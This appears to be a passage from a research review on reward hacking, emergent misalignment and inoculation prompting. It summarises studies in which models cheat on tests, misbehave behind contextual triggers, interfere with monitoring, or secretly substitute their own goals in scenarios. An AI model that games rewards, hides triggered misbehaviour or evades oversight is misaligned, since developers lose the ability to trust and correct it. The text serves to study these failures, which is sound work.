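The wider misbehaviour doesn't always appear, even without permission to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the Anthropic results and found little misbehaviour on most of their tests. Models asked to cheat misbehaved most on average, the opposite of what Anthropic found, but the researchers acknowledged that the error bars were too wide to conclude much. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding tasks. Both models learned to cheat, even on tasks quite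 unlike those in training, and sought reward more often than before, but neither became egregiously misaligned. So what a model learns from being rewarded for cheating seems to depend on the model and the tasks as well as the instructions.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* means telling a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is permitted or requested, so that the behaviour spreads less to other situations. Two groups introduced it in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Both trained models to imitate answers, without any reward.

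In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model picked up both habits and used them on other subjects. The researchers then trained it on the same answers but began each example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

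Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" likewise greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour caused by training on each of three sets of examples. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each set. One set contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programs that passed the one test shown in the question but failed on other inputs. Adding an instruction to the training prompts that asked for such programs made the model cheat less and solve more problems properly once the instruction was removed. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

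Unrelated instructions, such as one about avoiding a certain programming language, worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues found that in four of the five cases they examined, instructions that made the model misbehave more strongly before training tended to be better inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so no instruction made it cheat. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

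#### Why permission might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. Training a model to imitate an answer raises the probability of that answer, and the push is stronger if the answer was unlikely. For a choice between two answers, the push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the imitated answer. If the model would answer a maths question in Spanish 2 per cent of the time, 1 − p is 0.98. If an instruction raises that probability to 95 per cent, 1 − p falls to 0.05, so the push is about a twentieth as strong and training does little to change how the model speaks in general. This is similar to blocking in animals, where a squirrel that already expects fruit learns little from a new smell.

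MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that the model associates cheating with other bad behavior, because people who cheat against instructions in its training text often do other bad things too. Learning to cheat may therefore make the model more like those people in general, and permission to cheat breaks that association.

Tan and colleagues showed that an instruction can work through associations a model has already learned. They first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct instruction to use capitals.

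The two explanations are compatible, since an association can make a behaviour less surprising. But the calculation above applies to imitation, whereas under reinforcement learning the model has to produce the cheat itself before it can learn from it, and permission can also make it start cheating sooner. Success under reinforcement learning therefore doesn't confirm that surprise is the mechanism.

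### Misbehaviour behind contextual triggers

An inoculated model might not have learned the wider misbehaviour, or might have learned to misbehave only in situations that resemble its training. Standard tests can't distinguish between these possibilities because they leave out anything that resembles the training instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The resulting models misbehaved when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" or given other harmless instructions. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not.

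In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in an unusual format. Models trained without inoculation said they were Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked for their name in this format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them claimed to be Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time when tested without an instruction. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100 per cent. The rate was still substantial when they replaced it with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from zero to 90 per cent across models that differed only in their random seed.

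Diluting the bad examples with helpful conversation had a similar result. When insecure code made up a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but the figure was 22.3 per cent when it had to format its answers like code.

All of this evidence comes from imitation, so it doesn't directly contradict the Anthropic result. Dubiński and colleagues tested two features that reinforcement learning usually has: the model learns from its own answers, and those answers include written reasoning. Under its training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time when it had learned from its own answers, compared with 21.6 per cent when it had learned from another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1 misbehaved 3.1 per cent of the time when the training answers included reasoning, compared with 18.4 per cent in an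 earlier experiment without it. Some of that drop must have another cause, because the rate was only 6.3 per cent when the researchers deleted the reasoning from the same answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also tried an imitation version of their method, in which they added permission to finished episodes of cheating and trained a model to copy them. This did not prevent the misbehaviour.

Reward training thus seems to make inoculation work better, but it doesn't remove the hidden misbehaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), models inoculated during reinforcement learning still misbehaved broadly whenever the training instruction was present.

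These models' values vary with context, so a test in only one context would miss part of what a model had learned to pursue.

### Giving permission in advance

Developers can't always control the instructions in later training, so Jose and Stastny tried putting the permission in text given to the model beforehand, as did O'Brien and colleagues.

Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. After training on them, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. The researchers then gave it the same reward for passing faulty tests as before, but with no permission to cheat in the instructions. It became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs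 without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the four highest of the nine scores would all fall in the first group only once in 126 times (p = 0.008).

Part of the difference existed before the model received any reward, because the documents alone made it more willing to interfere with the monitoring system. But the two groups still differed when Jose and Stastny left out the test for this interference. They suggest that the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and bad behaviour instead of breaking it.

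The same method worked when it only had to create a new link. Jose and Stastny wrote other documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a connection Llama doesn't normally show. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, Llama gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. So earlier text can steer what a model learns from a reward, but the model's stated opinions poorly predicted how the reward would change it. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked better.

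O'Brien and colleagues had more success with an invented word. They first trained a model on documents that used the word to name a special mode in which AI systems could misbehave for the sake of research while behaving well everywhere else. They then trained the model to imitate risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with instructions saying it was in this mode. When tested without the word, it gave harmful answers to 21 per cent of similar questions, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same instructions in training but had not been trained on the documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the figures were 17 and 41 per cent. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about as well on the broader tests.

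The two methods probably gave different results because O'Brien and colleagues' documents taught the model that the new word marked a separate mode. The word appeared during training but not afterwards, so the model could tie the bad advice to that mode. Jose and Stastny's documents had to change what cheating meant everywhere. In support of this explanation, documents in which the new word only made an AI talk about baking or another harmless subject also reduced misbehaviour after imitation, by about 9 percentage points on similar questions and 13 on broader tests. These harmless versions did not work under reinforcement learning, so the meaning of the word mattered too.

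The boundary was also imperfect. Telling the model that it was "in quarantine mode", without using the invented word, raised its rate of harmful advice from 21 to 51 per cent, about as high as without the treatment. More documents did not reliably reduce misbehaviour, which was lowest with about 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) and higher with 1.8 billion. Settings that worked for a model with 120 billion adjustable numbers did not work consistently for one with 30 billion.

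#### Differences between runs

O'Brien and colleagues also rewarded models directly for dangerous advice, repeating the training with different random seeds. Models began to give such advice at widely different points in different runs. Misbehaviour outside the special mode stayed low in every run when the documents covered a mixture of unsafe behaviours. It spread in at least one run with each narrower set of documents, and also with ordinary inoculation prompting.

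Two copies of a model trained with the same reward, instructions and text can end up behaving very differently. Chance matters more in reinforcement learning than in imitation, because a cheat that happens to succeed early might change what the model tries next.

Chance differences between runs don't hide every other effect, though. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the highest and lowest runs with the documents were 0.18 apart, but even the lowest was above every run without them. With only four or five runs per condition, an experiment could easily miss a rare outcome. If one run in ten goes wrong, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of five runs will (0.9⁵).

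### Different pretraining, same later training

The documents in these experiments were added after most of pretraining was over. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the training text from the start. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. For one model, these documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they showed AI systems behaving well.

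Tice and colleagues tested the models with scenarios that offered one good action and one bad one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could give the new system the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. They also kept some scenarios out of the invented documents to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

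| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing between two options would choose the bad one half the time. The scores of 45 and 51 per cent are close to that, so they are weak evidence on whether stories about badly behaved AI make models behave badly. Good examples had a much clearer effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover.

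All four models then received the same further training, to imitate good answers and to prefer the better of two. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one pretrained on extra text about good AI behaviour. The effect of the extra text therefore persisted through later training, as the maze agents' early preferences did. The model pretrained on extra text about *bad* AI behaviour now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model has learned well.

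The good examples also worked when they came late. A model that read them only at the very end of pretraining, and read about a tenth as many, chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time after the later training, without any special instruction. The figure was 13.2 per cent for the model that had read them throughout pretraining.

It is less clear that the documents changed what the models would pursue. The models chose between two written options after training on thousands of documents about what a good AI would choose. The later training didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks like coding, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat with other seeds. Tice and colleagues also found that the good examples did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI in which the benefits of similar documents often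 did not last through further training or carry over to more realistic tests.

### Selection and prior leanings

Mallen and Shlegeris try to account for both reward and earlier influences in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. In their model, a motivation gains influence during training if the actions it leads to earn reward. Its final influence also depends on how readily the network would have formed it anyway, which they call its prior. They compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which a prior probability is multiplied by the strength of the evidence.

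An invented example shows how this could account for inoculation. Suppose three motivations share control of a model before reward training: following instructions has 90 per cent of the influence, a narrow habit of cheating on tests has 9 per cent, and a general willingness to do harm has 1 per cent. If the instructions don't allow cheating, following them loses reward. Say this cuts its weight to a hundredth, from 90 to 0.9, and leaves the others at 9 and 1. The total is now 10.9, so the new shares are 0.9 ÷ 10.9, 9 ÷ 10.9 and 1 ÷ 10.9. If the instructions do allow cheating, all three motivations lead to the same rewarded action and nothing changes:

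| Motivation | Before reward | After, without permission | After, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 90% | 8% | 90% |
| Habit of cheating on tests | 9% | 83% | 9% |
| Willingness to do harm | 1% | 9% | 1% |

When the model has no permission to cheat, its willingness to do harm becomes about nine times as influential, even though nobody rewarded harm, because the reward weakens the main motive competing with it. When the model has permission, it still cheats in training, but only because it is following instructions, and it stops when the instructions change. Pretraining text would act by changing the first column.

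Nobody can yet measure the numbers in the first column for a real model, so the theory could not have predicted that cheating would spread to other misbehaviour much more in Llama than in Kimi K2.5.

Mallen and Shlegeris discuss what the priors might favour, but the considerations conflict. A single general aim, such as getting reward, may be simpler for a network to represent than a separate habit for every task, but separate habits may be quicker to act on. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which might make a model more likely to end up with a long-term goal. One reader objected that such counting is worthless without knowing which goals networks tend to form.

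Developers add another kind of selection when they test models and retrain the ones they dislike. For example, they could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wanted reward would accept and reveal its motive, but one that wanted to be released might refuse. Such testing could remove models that want reward and leave those that are better at hiding what they want.

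The theory also mostly assumes that only the final balance of rewards matters. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that early events might change the rest of training. For example, a model caught cheating a few times early on might never try a subtler cheat that would have been rewarded. They think this is somewhat plausible, and that their theory won't be much help if it is common. The differences between O'Brien and colleagues' runs suggest that early events have this kind of effect at least sometimes.

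*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that AI systems with lasting memories might revise their aims after training ends, as people do, by thinking about them and picking up ideas from one another. If they do, this influence may come to outweigh the others, and neither the reward nor the prior would be enough to predict what the systems end up wanting.
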